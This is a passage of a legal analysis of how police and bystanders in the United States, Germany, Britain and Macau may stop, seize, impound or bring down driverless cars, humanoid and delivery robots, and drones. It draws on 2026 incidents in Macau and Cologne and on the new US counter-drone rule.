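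Georgia has allowed cars without human drivers since 2017. It requires registration and insurance but no special state permit like California's, and it has no equivalent of the 30-second rule. Atlanta's police order therefore depends on a hotline that Waymo chooses to provide. If Waymo answered slowly, the city could complain, but no state agency could cut the company's permitted hours or fleet in response. The police order became widely known in February 2026, after a Waymo drove into an active police response on Cheshire Bridge Road.

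A state that regulates driverless cars more lightly can still impose stronger penalties. Texas has for years treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, so police there can ticket the owner. A fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to a large company, but it is more than California's notice costs.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each approved self-driving car behaves. A car that travels with nobody able to take over also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. Regulators can fine these companies or withdraw their permission. Unlike the older duty to stop, the Act deals specifically with how police stop and seize self-driving cars.

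The British government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so much of the detail depends on regulations and on the conditions in each licence. Those conditions would be a good place to set a time limit for sending the stop command once police ask for it, which California did not do.

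## Seizing a robot on the pavement or in a public place

Once a robot has stopped, police can often leave it with its operator. They usually take it away because it is still dangerous or may be evidence of a crime. They should return it to its owner when the danger has passed if they removed it as a hazard, but may keep it until a criminal case ends if they hold it as evidence.

Police twice had to decide in 2026 whether to keep a small humanoid robot, both apparently made by the Chinese company Unitree. Police in Macau led one away and gave it back, while police in Cologne kept the other.

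### The American rules

The Fourth Amendment protects property as well as people. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1984, police seize property when they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it. In Soldal v. Cook County (1992), sheriff's deputies stood by while a landlord's workers towed away a family's mobile home. The Court unanimously held that this was a seizure, although the deputies had not searched the home. An officer who carries off a delivery robot therefore needs a justification, even if the lid stays shut. Pushing the robot a few metres out of the way and leaving it for the operator hardly affects anyone's possession, and a court would probably find it reasonable even if it counted as a seizure.

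American police can remove a hazard without a warrant or a suspect under what courts call community caretaking, which means protecting the public rather than investigating crime. In South Dakota v. Opperman (1976), the Supreme Court described the power to remove vehicles that impede traffic or threaten safety as "beyond challenge". The case was about a car, but the reasoning fits a heavy robot stuck across a wheelchair ramp just as well.

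In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that police in Cornelius, Oregon, could not use their community caretaking power to tow a car from its owners' driveway, where it was in nobody's way. In 2017 the same court ruled that Los Angeles police needed a fresh justification to keep a car for 30 days after its licensed owner had come to collect it. So if a technician arrives with a van and can show that the robot will stay switched off, police will struggle to justify keeping it as a hazard. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that community caretaking does not let officers enter a home. If the robot has rolled into its owner's house, they need consent, a warrant or an emergency.

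Police who want a robot as evidence normally need a warrant based on probable cause. They can take it without one if they are lawfully in a place where they can see and reach it, and it is immediately apparent that the robot is evidence of a crime. They may also hold it briefly while they ask a judge for a warrant, if somebody might otherwise destroy the evidence.

A robot that hurts someone because of a software fault may not be evidence of any crime. Police could then have no ground to keep it once it is safe, even though the injured person's lawyer would want its data preserved. The lawyer can demand in writing that the company preserve it. A company that destroys evidence after such a demand risks penalties in court, but this protects the data less well than police custody would.

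Taking the robot does not give police the right to read its memory. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one lawfully taken from someone they have arrested. A humanoid that has walked around its owner's home with its cameras on may hold equally private material. Officers with probable cause can search a car without a warrant, so police might argue that a wheeled robot is a vehicle, but getting a warrant is safer than testing that argument at trial. Police should also apply for the warrant promptly, because in 2009 a federal appeals court ruled out evidence from a hard drive after an agent had waited 21 days to seek one.

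### The German rules

German law deals with danger and evidence in separate statutes. In North Rhine-Westphalia, section 43 of the Police Act lets officers secure an object to avert a present danger, meaning that harm has begun or is imminent. They can also secure it to protect its owner from loss or damage, which might cover a delivery robot stranded in a park overnight. Section 44 requires them to give the person affected a certificate stating the reason and to inform the owner without delay. Under section 46, they must return the object once the reason no longer applies, and whoever was responsible for the danger pays the cost.

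Police can take a robot as evidence under section 94 of the Code of Criminal Procedure if it may be significant for an investigation. This threshold is fairly low, but police must suspect an offence and act proportionately. If the holder won't hand over the robot voluntarily, police must formally seize it. Under section 98, only a judge can order this, except in urgent cases, when a prosecutor or certain police officers can. If the holder objects, the officer should ask a court within three days to confirm the seizure. The holder can also ask for a court ruling at any time.

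### Macau: led away and returned

At about 9 p.m. on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies was using her phone on a street in Macau's Patane district when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. According to Landymore's *Robot Escorted Away By Cops After Terrorizing Old Woman*, it was a Unitree G1. It belonged to an education centre, and a man in his fifties was operating it.

A representative of the centre said the woman had stopped in the middle of the walkway and the robot had waited behind her because it couldn't get past. Staff were supervising the robot, which was running partly on programmed movements and partly by remote control, according to the Macau Daily Times article *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*. The woman shouted at the robot while a crowd gathered. She then told police she felt unwell and went to hospital, and was later discharged.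 Police said the robot had not touched her.

A video shows two officers leading the robot away, one with a hand on its shoulder. Police later stressed that they "did not seize" it, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026). Lusa's *Macau* (2026) reports that officers took it away to prevent further incidents. Both accounts could be true, because officers can walk a robot away from a confrontation with its operator's cooperation and return it nearby without formally taking it into custody. An American court might still ask how long the officers had the robot and whether the operator was free to refuse.

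The police returned the robot to the operator and reminded him to avoid causing danger or alarm. They had little reason to keep it. The immediate trouble, a quarrel, had ended when the robot left, and the woman made no complaint. The operator had told officers he was running a test, so they did not need the robot's memory to find out who was controlling it.

Macau legislators Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng called the existing rules "inadequate" and proposed compulsory registration, liability insurance and better on-site supervision. In June another legislator, José Pereira Coutinho, was still asking the government to define robots in law (Marques, 2026, *Coutinho seeks clear definition of rights and duties of robots*). Registration would have made little difference that evening because police easily found the operator, but insurance would have mattered if the robot had knocked the woman over.

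### Cologne: kept as evidence

Shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026, a 16-year-old girl was standing with two friends near a fast-food restaurant in Cologne. Police say a red-and-gold humanoid robot about 120 cm tall came up behind her, touched her buttocks and made thrusting movements towards her. Its 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion allegedly livestreamed this with commentary.

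The police received a call at 12:20 a.m., according to Freund's *Roboter belästigt Minderjährige*. Watson's *Roboter begrapscht 16-Jährige in Köln* cites a police spokesman as saying that the two were loading the robot into the boot of a Volkswagen when officers arrived. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mädchen in Köln von Roboter sexuell belästigt* (2026) reports that it was already in the boot.

German police took the robot as evidence, along with both suspects' phones, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*. They therefore did not need to argue that it was dangerous. A robot that its owner is packing up to take home is hardly a present danger, though police might have argued that it would soon be out again, since older videos show it making similar movements in front of young women.

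The robot may help investigators work out what caused its movements. They are considering whether somebody steered it or programmed the movements beforehand, or whether it acted by itself. The owner said on TikTok that it had dodged a passer-by and bumped into the girl by accident. Ralf Beck, a control engineering specialist in Düsseldorf, told Freund that an owner can teach such a robot a sequence of movements, but somebody normally has to trigger it with an app or a remote control. If so, the phones may be more useful than the robot, because investigators could compare the time of any command with the livestream.

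It is less clear which crime the evidence would prove. Police are investigating a sexually motivated insult, not sexual harassment. Section 184i of the Criminal Code punishes touching another person's body in a sexual way. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice said that, in principle, the offender's own body must touch the victim's, according to SBS News' *로봇이 성추행하고 SNS 생중계"…독일을 발칵 뒤집은 사건*. That case did not involve a robot, and lawyers disagree about what it means for this one. Nicole Mutschke thinks the offence requires contact between two people. Arndt Kempgens sees no difference between using a hand and a robot as an extended arm.

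The law professor Frauke Rostalski also thinks the harassment offence could apply, because it hardly matters to the victim whether a hand, a stick or a robot touched her. That seems right about the victim's experience, but German courts cannot extend a criminal offence beyond its wording to a defendant's disadvantage, so the harassment charge could still fail. Even then, a suspected insult is enough for seizure under section 94.

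Cologne's police spokesman, Christoph Bermel, called the case "new territory for us", according to ABC News. In mid-October police were questioning those involved again, and neither suspect faced charges.

The main difference from the Macau case was the alleged crime. If the woman in Macau had said the robot hit her and the operator had denied steering it, police there would have had a much better reason to keep it. Both robots were small and had a known operator, so neither the model nor the risk of further harm explains the different outcomes.

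People online joked that Macau's police had "arrested" a robot, but the word is wrong for both that case and the one in Cologne, and an officer who took it seriously could overlook the owner's rights. Police must bring an arrested person before a judge quickly, usually within a day or two, but they can hold a robot for months. The owner, who may not be suspected of anything, is the one with an interest in getting it back.

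### Handling the robot at the scene

Police have much more published guidance on seizing phones and computers than on seizing robots. The table shows which steps rest on existing guidance or law and which are inferences from it.

| Step | What officers can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Look for the operator, keep people back, stay clear of the robot's arms and wheels | Inference |
| Halt | Ask the operator to stop it; otherwise use the emergency stop or phone the company | Manufacturers' instructions; emergency plans where a state publishes them |
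| Record | Photograph the robot, its screen, lights, labels and surroundings; note the time and who touched it | Guidance on electronic evidence |
| Isolate the battery | Switch the robot off; remove the battery if it is undamaged and designed to come out easily | Inference from battery safety guidance |
| Cut network links | Separate the robot from phones and controllers; block its radio signals if possible | Guidance on phones, applied to robots by inference |
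| Store | Label it and lock it up, away from anything that burns easily | Guidance on evidence and damaged electric cars |
| Notify the owner | Explain why police took it, where it is and how to object | Law in North Rhine-Westphalia; varies in the United States |

Officers should take the photographs before switching anything off, unless the robot is about to hurt someone. A screen may show an error message or the name of a connected user that will disappear when the power goes off.

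A G1 weighs about 35 kg, so two officers can carry one, but its joints could trap their fingers. It is easiest to have the operator make it sit or lie down first. Walking it away under its own power, as the officers in Macau seem to have done, avoids lifting it but leaves somebody else in control, which is fine if the operator is cooperative but a bad idea if the operator is a suspect.

Police who seize a robot have to choose whether to switch it off. Leaving it on preserves temporary memory, but somebody might use the network connection to erase records or start the motors. In Riley, the Supreme Court noted that police can protect a phone from remote erasure by switching it off or removing its battery, or by leaving it on in a bag that blocks radio waves. Patrol cars do not carry bags big enough for a humanoid robot. If the robot could injure someone, switching it off is usually the better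 choice, even if some data is lost.

Removing a SIM card cuts the mobile connection but leaves Wi-Fi and Bluetooth working. The officers in Cologne probably also removed the most likely remote controls by taking both phones. But someone else who has the owner's password might still be able to delete records from a company's servers, so police need to ask the company quickly to preserve those records, even if it is abroad and they cannot compel it to.

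After switching a robot off, officers should leave it off until a specialist examines it. The US National Institute of Justice gives the same advice about computers, because starting one changes the data on it. Restarting a robot might also make it stand up.

Batteries can catch fire hours or days after damage. American guidance for damaged electric cars recommends keeping them at least 50 feet (15 metres) from buildings and other vehicles. A robot's battery is much smaller and presumably needs less space, but whoever seizes a robot that has been in a collision should not store it overnight in a room full of paper files.

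Police may have to notify others besides the owner. In the Cologne case, the owner was 16, so police would normally have to deal with his parents as well.

### Impounding delivery robots

Cities also need a routine way to remove a delivery robot that has broken down or that its company has abandoned. California's Vehicle Code may already provide one. Its definition of a vehicle includes a device that moves property along a highway, and it counts the pavement as part of the highway and pedestrians as traffic. Section 22651 lets police and some parking staff remove a vehicle left where it obstructs traffic or creates a hazard. Together, these provisions seem to cover an immobile robot blocking a pavement, although a company could argue that legislators were thinking of cars.

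The code also gives owners a quick way to object. Under section 22852, the agency must send notice within 48 hours. The owner has ten days to request a hearing, which the agency must hold within another 48 hours. Both 48-hour periods exclude weekends and holidays. The procedure assumes that the agency can look up a registered owner, but for a delivery robot it may have only the plate on the casing.

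A city can avoid arguments about definitions by putting a removal clause in the company's permit. Cities already do this with rental scooters, whose operators accept that the city may collect badly parked scooters and charge for their return. A similar clause for robots should set a deadline for the company to collect the robot before the city does, a storage fee, and a rule on who pays if city workers damage it.

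San Francisco's 2017 ordinance reduced the need for impounding in another way. It limited testing to three robots per company and nine across the city, at up to 3 mph (about 5 km/h), with a person within 30 feet (9 metres) of each. That person could move a stuck robot immediately. But paying someone to walk behind each robot removes much of the reason for using one, so cities that allow remotely supervised fleets will need another way to clear stuck robots from the pavement.

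A permit clause does not bind a company that never applied for a permit. San Francisco had this problem in 2018, when companies put rental scooters on its streets before it had a permit system. City crews impounded scooters that were blocking pavements. A robot ordinance should therefore also cover machines without permits. In Germany, state road laws generally let the authorities order an end to unpermitted use of a street, or remove the object at the user's expense if an order would have no effect.

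City staff must also deal with the robot's cargo. Opperman allows American police to list the contents of an impounded car if they follow a standard procedure, and the same approach would make sense for a robot's cargo compartment. The contents usually belong to a customer who has done nothing wrong. Staff can photograph a hot meal and throw it away, but they should call the company at once if they find medicine.

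## Bringing down a runaway drone

Police can lift a stuck delivery robot out of the road, but an American officer who knocks down a runaway drone may be committing a federal crime. Federal law treats even a small drone as an aircraft, so statutes written to protect airliners also cover it. Jamming or hacking the drone can break communications and computer-crime laws. Since July 2026, state and local police have had a lawful way to bring drones down, but very few officers have the required training. The procedure also works much better for a planned event than for a drone that appears unexpectedly.

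### The laws that protect a drone in flight

The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (6 U.S.C. 124n) exempts some government agencies from six federal criminal laws. It lets them detect and track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt its controls, take control of it, confiscate it, or use reasonable force to disable or destroy it. Private citizens have no such exemption, so a homeowner who shoots at a drone can face prosecution.

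| Law | What it forbids | Police action it could cover | Does section 124n set it aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destruction statute | Damaging or disabling an aircraft | Shooting or netting a drone | Yes |
| Aircraft piracy statute | Seizing control of an aircraft | Taking over its controls | Yes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Breaking into or damaging a computer | Hacking its software | Yes |
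| Satellite interference statute | Obstructing satellite transmissions | Jamming or faking its GPS signal | Yes |
| Wiretap Act | Intercepting the content of communications | Decoding its video or commands | Yes |
| Pen register statute | Recording signalling data without a court order | Reading its identifier from the control signal | Yes |
| Communications Act, section 301 | Transmitting without authority | Switching on a jammer | No |
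| Communications Act, section 333 | Deliberately interfering with authorised radio signals | Jamming the control link | No |

A prosecutor might well decline to charge an officer who brought down a drone to save lives, and the piracy statute requires wrongful intent. But destroying an aircraft carries up to 20 years in prison, and few police lawyers would advise officers to rely on a prosecutor's discretion.

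### From a few federal agencies to local police

Congress first created the exemption in the Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018. It covered only the Justice and Homeland Security departments, and only when protecting sites they had identified as high-risk. The military and the Energy Department have separate powers for their own sites. Local officers could take part only if the FBI deputised them as members of a federal task force.

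In July 2025 the Justice Department recommended to a Senate committee that all state and local forces get these powers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US government gives wider responsibilities to local authorities for C-UAS training, certification* (2026). (C-UAS, short for "counter-unmanned aircraft system", is the official term for counter-drone work.) Congress agreed in the SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. State, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies can now act under their own authority to protect people, facilities, public gatherings, critical infrastructure and prisons. The Act overrides state and local laws that would hinder them. These powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress extends them.

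The two departments issued the detailed rule on 1 July 2026. It took effect that day, before the public had commented on it, partly because of the football World Cup. Host cities had more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace during the tournament, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026).

### What an agency has to do, in order

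The Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, which the Justice Department issued in identical form, first sets training requirements. Officers who will only detect drones and warn operators take a free online course of about an hour. Officers who will carry out mitigation must pass a two-week residential course at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama, and hold a federal drone pilot's certificate. Contractors may maintain the equipment but not use it against a drone. The officers' agency must also adopt a written policy, have a lawyer review it, and confirm every year that it has done so.

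Agencies are also limited in the equipment they can use. One federal list gives the permitted categories of technology, and another gives specific models. If no model in a category is listed yet, the rule lets an agency use any model in that category once the operator has completed the manufacturer's training. However, in *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, authorised transmissions only from listed models. An agency with an unlisted jammer would apparently need separate permission to use it.

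Each operation then needs a plan, which a senior official signs and a lawyer certifies. The agency sends it to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security at least seven days ahead. A plan can last up to 30 days, or up to 365 days for a fixed site such as a prison, power station or regularly used stadium.

An agency planning mitigation must also give 30 days' notice through a federal portal or, if that isn't feasible, enough notice for the federal agencies to finish their reviews. The Justice and Homeland Security departments don't approve or reject the operation, and the agency can go ahead if they don't reply. But the agency must coordinate with the FAA, which can restrict the airspace.

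If a drone poses an imminent risk to human life and there is no time to coordinate, an exception lets officers act first and notify the federal agencies within two hours. They must already have the mitigation certificate and authorised equipment. The exception doesn't mention property, so a drone about to crash into an empty warehouse would not qualify.

At the scene, the certified operator must decide whether the drone is a "credible threat". It is one if a reasonable person with the operator's training would see an "articulable risk", one they could put into words, to the people or places under protection. The definition adapts the test that federal agents have used since 2018, which the Department of Justice's *Guidance from the Attorney General* (2020) reflects, according to HSToday. Earlier incursions at the same place can support the decision, but there must also be some present sign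 that this particular drone is dangerous.

The operator must also respond proportionately, using the least disruptive method that will work, and should warn the drone's pilot first if there is time. The operator must not bring the drone down if doing so would endanger the public more than leaving it alone. A supervisor can order the operator to hold back, but cannot order mitigation when the operator thinks the conditions aren't met. This limit is unusual in a police force, but sensible because the supervisor may not have taken the course.

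The agency must notify the FAA's designated contact point within five minutes of switching on a mitigation system, or as soon as practicable. An airliner approaching a runway at 260 km/h covers more than 20 kilometres in five minutes, so the notice may come too late to protect the nearest aircraft. Coordination beforehand protects aircraft much better, but police may skip it in an emergency. They must still make reasonable efforts to check that the target isn't an aircraft they know to be flying there lawfully.

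The agency must report within 48 hours what it did, why, with what equipment and to what effect. If somebody was hurt, or the equipment interfered with other aircraft or damaged property, the agency must tell the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security immediately. Knowingly skipping the federal coordination can bring a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that a first procedural lapse brings no fine if the agency acted in good faith and reports itself.

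### Few officers can use the powers

By 1 July 2026 the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies in mitigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Only about one in 390 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies had anyone with the training. Within two years, the two departments expect about 1,500 agencies to qualify for detection and about 150 for mitigation, which would leave more than 99% of police agencies unable to stop a drone themselves.

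More of the country has some cover than the figures show, because a qualified agency can help its neighbours under a written agreement. A state police team could serve every town in the state this way. But a team two hours' drive away would arrive too late to stop a drone whose battery lasts half an hour.

On 6 October, 29 governors from both parties asked the federal government for more places at the Huntsville centre and for regional courses (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). They also wanted a course for prison staff and more training for the National Guard. The rule already provides for a shorter prison course, so the governors may have been asking for something broader, or for that course to start.

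The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, calls the single training site a bottleneck. Its *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), published in late October, still used the July figure of 46 agencies. The Chamber wants the final rule to require more sites, or at least a plan for them. The Attorney General can already authorise extra sites but doesn't have to.

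Crenshaw and Roberti also complain that the rule lists cameras, microphones and radar as detection equipment anyone can use without the new powers, but leaves out passive radio receivers. Power companies and other private firms have long used these receivers to locate drones over their sites, and now can't be sure whether that is legal. The FAA has proposed that sites seeking a ban on nearby drone flights should be able to receive Remote ID, which is itself a radio signal. Crenshaw and Roberti argue that these sites will also need wider radio detection, because people with bad intentions are the least likely to broadcast an honest identity. That seems fair, and the departments could settle it with a sentence in the final rule.

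### The mobile phone industry's objection

CTIA, the trade association for American wireless companies, challenged the legal basis for jamming in August 2026. It is concerned that a jammer aimed at a drone can also cut off phone calls, possibly including calls to 911. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes four petitions against orders and rulings that FCC staff issued on 2 July.

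Section 333 of the Communications Act bans deliberate interference with authorised radio signals, and it is not among the laws that the SAFER SKIES Act sets aside. FCC staff nevertheless ruled that police who follow the federal rule share the federal government's immunity. CTIA replies that only agents of the federal government can share its immunity, whereas the rule describes local police as acting independently. The FCC's theory looks strained, because the Act's main change was to make local police independent of the federal task forces.

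A better argument for the FCC's result is that Section 124n expressly lets trained police interfere with radio communications "used to control" a drone. Congress would hardly have written that while intending another statute to forbid it. But this argument covers only the drone's own control link, not the phones of people nearby.

CTIA's practical requests are easier to accept. It wants a closely monitored pilot programme before wider use, and proposes that police notify affected networks, coordinate with them or get their approval before jamming. It also wants the FCC to apply its "stop buzzer" rules, which require a contact who can shut off a transmission that causes interference. Police can easily warn a network before a stadium match, but may be unable to when a drone appears without notice. A contact who can switch off the jammer would help in both cases.

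The FCC asked for responses to the petitions, with final replies due on 29 September. Its radio authorisation for police is also temporary, lasting 180 days from 2 July and expiring in the last days of December 2026 unless the FCC renews or replaces it. If it lapses, certified officers would still be exempt from the aircraft and computer laws but would have no general permission to transmit.

### Is a harmless flyaway a credible threat?

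Suppose a 900-gram camera drone loses the link to its controller and drifts over a town at 60 metres. Many drones return to their take-off point or land when this happens, but this one has a faulty compass and keeps going. Its owner meant no harm and has already phoned the police.

A runaway drone is probably a credible threat over a crowded school sports day, but probably not over empty fields, where it is hard to name anyone or anything it endangers. The definition does not require hostile intent. The signs it lists include breaking FAA flight requirements and failing to respond to warnings, and a drone with no working link can't respond. Adams (2026), in *Breaking the Law Within the Law*, reports that the FBI trains operators to ask whether a drone is a credible threat or belongs to an unaware hobbyist, but both could be true of a flyaway.

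Even if the drone is a threat, the response must be proportionate. If the drone's motors stopped at 60 metres, it would hit the ground at about 120 km/h, or somewhat less with air resistance. Dropping it on the children would be worse than letting it pass overhead. Jamming the control link would achieve nothing while the link was down, and could stop the owner from reconnecting. Taking control by radio and landing the drone would be the best method, but it may not work if the drone's receiver has failed.

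The requirement to file a plan 30 days ahead is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can predict a flyaway. Unless the drone enters an area that already has a plan, police can act only under the emergency exception, which requires an imminent risk to life and a certified officer nearby with the right equipment. A flyaway that threatens only property will almost never meet those conditions.

Under the rule, catching a flying drone by hand or with a net counts as mitigation and requires the higher certificate, even if an officer just grabs one hovering at head height. Fixed netting on a building does not count. It seems very unlikely that an officer would be prosecuted for grabbing a drone above a pushchair, but the final rule could usefully exempt this.

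Without touching the drone, most police forces can still follow it by eye or with a camera, move people out from underneath, warn air traffic control, and ask the owner how much battery is left. Police1's *From overhead to on the ground* (2026) reports that John Yeast, a county police commander in Missouri, told colleagues to prepare for unauthorised drones at events whether or not their agency can disable or take control of them. Once the drone is on the ground, any officer can collect it under ordinary police powers.

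### A drone with no radio link

A harder case is a drone that follows a stored route and neither sends nor receives control signals. Somebody may have programmed it that way to avoid jamming, or it may be a survey drone whose route contains a mistake. Some drones in the war in Ukraine also avoid radio by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot.

The first tools that American police were due to receive all work by radio. Mike Torphy of the FBI said in a talk before the rule came out that the initial list would cover radio detection, jamming and takeover, according to Adams, who works for the counter-drone company DroneShield. The official list is on an FBI portal open only to people in law enforcement and related fields, so outsiders can't easily check whether it has grown since.

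| Method | Flyaway that has lost its link | Drone on a stored route with no link |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | No benefit; may stop the owner reconnecting | No effect |
| Radio takeover | May allow a safe landing if the receiver works | No effect, because the drone isn't listening |
| Jamming satellite navigation | May make it hover, drift or land | May work, unless it steers by camera or other sensors |
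| Net or interceptor drone | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Gun or laser | Can bring it down, in pieces | Can bring it down, in pieces |

Jamming satellite navigation is the only radio method with much chance against a drone on a stored route. It is also the most likely to affect crewed aircraft, ambulances and everyone else who relies on GPS. The rule's definition of radio equipment includes GPS jammers, but federal reviewers might reasonably refuse to list a powerful one for use in a city. Even if the jamming worked, nobody could be sure where the drone would come down.

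Police may not notice the drone if they rely on radio detectors. Radar can find it by sending out pulses and detecting their echoes, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019), and cameras and microphones may help at short range. Police need no counter-drone certificate for any of these, although some radars require an FCC licence.

Section 124n allows reasonable force, which doesn't rule out nets, interceptor drones or guns, but officers are limited to the equipment list. If nets aren't on it, a certified officer who fires one at a drone loses the exemption from the aircraft destruction statute. Local police then have no clearly lawful way to stop a drone that doesn't respond to radio signals, unless they can show that necessity justified their actions. Adding nets and interceptor drones to the list, with training in where a drone is likely to fall,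 would help more in these cases than training more people to use jammers.

Police can also ask for help from federal agencies, which aren't limited to the local equipment list. In November 2026 five federal departments signed an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone technology. The FAA will review each proposed system and can restrict the airspace if it sees a danger, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The departments did not publish the agreement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military had shown on the southern border that high-energy lasers could work safely alongside civil aviation, but for now lasers are more likely to be used at military bases than at school events.

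### Germany and Britain

Under German police law, the power to act depends on the danger rather than on a list of equipment. State police can generally act against a present danger to people or property, whatever the drone owner intended, without having given 30 days' notice. This suits a flyaway much better than the American rule does. Police must still choose a proportionate method, so they would also have to consider where the drone will fall.

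In Germany, it is difficult to decide who should act because the 16 states run most policing, while the federal police protect borders, railways and major airports. After drone sightings halted flights at Munich airport in October 2025, the federal cabinet approved a bill to give the federal police explicit powers to jam, capture or shoot down drones. In November, the cabinet backed a change to the Aviation Security Act that would let the armed forces use weapons against drones when state police need help and there is a threat of an especially serious accident.

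In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects. That objection does not apply to a drone, which has no passengers. But the constitution also limits the use of the armed forces inside the country to exceptional situations, and a stray camera drone would rarely be one.

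Under Britain's Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, a police officer can order the person controlling a drone to land it if the officer reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent or detect certain offences. This is a good way to deal with a careless or defiant pilot, because the drone comes down under control and over a spot the pilot can see. It doesn't work for a flyaway, because the owner can't make the drone land.

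## What bystanders, security guards and recovery crews may do

A passer-by, a shopkeeper or a security guard will often reach a runaway robot before the police do, but none of them has police powers over it. If they damage the robot or carry it off, its owner can sue, and they must then show that a private defence covers what they did. These defences allow a good deal of force when the robot is about to hurt someone, but much less when it threatens only property.

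### The private defences

Self-defence and defence of others let a person use reasonable force against a robot that they reasonably believe is about to injure them or somebody else. The belief need not be correct, so someone who kicks over a delivery robot speeding towards a toddler would not normally owe its owner compensation, even if engineers later showed that it would have braked in time. These defences do not excuse careless harm to other people. If the rescuer throws a brick at the robot and hits a cyclist, the cyclist may have a claim.

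Defence of property is narrower. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Man arrested for shooting down a neighbor's drone* quotes the rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an unofficial summary of the common law that American courts often follow. A person may damage someone else's thing if they reasonably believe this is necessary to protect their own land or goods, and if the harm is "not unreasonable as compared with the harm threatened". The robot's owner then bears the loss. Because the rule refers to the person's own property, a shopkeeper defending a shop window has a stronger position than a passing stranger.

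The stranger might have to rely on private necessity, the form of the necessity defence that covers dangers to particular people or their property. Anyone who relies on it normally has to pay for the damage. In a well-known Minnesota case of 1910, a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm. The court held that they were entitled to do so, but that the shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock. Someone who grabs a parked bicycle and jams it under a runaway robot's wheels would likewise owe the bicycle's owner, and could then try to recover the money from whoever let the robot get away. (Public necessity, which covers dangers to a whole community, has different rules on payment.)

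An owner may also retake their property. If a thief runs off with a delivery robot, the company's technician can chase the thief and use reasonable force to get it back, normally after asking for it. A technician who finds the robot in the thief's garage a week later should go to the police or a court. The company pays for any injury or damage if the technician uses too much force or takes the robot from someone entitled to keep it.

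German law states some of these distinctions more clearly. Under section 228 of the Civil Code (LawEuro, *German Civil Code (BGB)*), anyone may damage or destroy a thing to avert a danger it poses to them or to another person, as long as the damage is necessary and in proportion to the danger. They owe compensation only if they caused the danger. Heinrich (2025), a law professor at Tübingen, explains in a student handout that the damage must not be disproportionately greater than the harm it prevents. It may therefore be somewhat greater, so the German rule allows more damage than the American one.

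Section 904 covers damage to something that is not the source of the danger, according to a handout by Kunovic, Thomas and Wenger at Freiburg. The bicycle would come under this section, and its owner could claim compensation. If a person is deliberately steering the robot at someone, the victim can also rely on ordinary self-defence, which does not require the same weighing of values.

Austrian law gives judges more discretion. Under *§ 1306a ABGB*, as published by JUSLINE, a judge decides whether someone who caused damage in an emergency must pay for it, and how much. The judge considers the size of the damage compared with the danger, and how wealthy each side is. This could produce fair results, but a bystander who has to act within seconds can't predict them.

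### Froomkin and Colangelo's case for self-help

*Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) is the fullest American treatment of the subject and covers questions such as how hard you may shove an office robot that rolls over your foot. Froomkin and Colangelo summarised a 2014 draft in *Self-defense against overflying drones*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. They start from the position that a robot's involvement should not change the general rule that a person who reasonably fears harm may respond in proportion to it. But because a robot is property, force that would be unreasonable against a human will often be reasonable against a robot.

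When the robot threatens only property, Froomkin and Colangelo judge a defender's response largely by whether it causes, or risks causing, more harm than the property is worth. Courts allow some margin for a hasty decision and consider how urgent the threat was, whether a milder response would have worked, and whether the response endangered bystanders. A landowner in a town would never be justified in shooting down a drone merely for flying over the land. A landowner in open country would not be justified either, because the damages for such a small trespass would be less than the value of the drone.

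The defender also usually has to guess what the robot is worth. As a result, Froomkin said in an interview, GE's *Robot Law* (2016), the fancier a drone looks, the less right you have to damage it. In their draft, he and Colangelo worry that manufacturers might therefore make cheap robots look expensive.

Most controversially, they argue that people should have broad rights to disable a robot that seems to be spying on them, because a drone will be gone before a court can act and its recordings may cause harm that money can't easily repair. They add that while drones are still unfamiliar, even violent self-help may be reasonable when the actual threat to privacy is slight or non-existent, provided there is little risk to others.

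Ryan Calo takes a narrower view in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, where he says that tort law "frowns on self-help" and that a person would probably need to face a physical threat to themselves, someone else or perhaps their property before shooting down a drone. In Government Technology's *Robotics Law Expert Weighs in on Drone Regulations and Drunk Droning*, he says that someone who hits a drone with a baseball bat may end up in two opposing claims, one for the drone's trespass and one for the damage to it.

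Calo's position seems safer to rely on, since a homeowner can easily mistake a lost drone for a spying one. The disagreement matters less for robots on the ground, because a householder who finds a delivery robot in the garden with its cameras running can protect their privacy by throwing a towel over it, with almost no harm to the owner.

### The problem of misjudged robots

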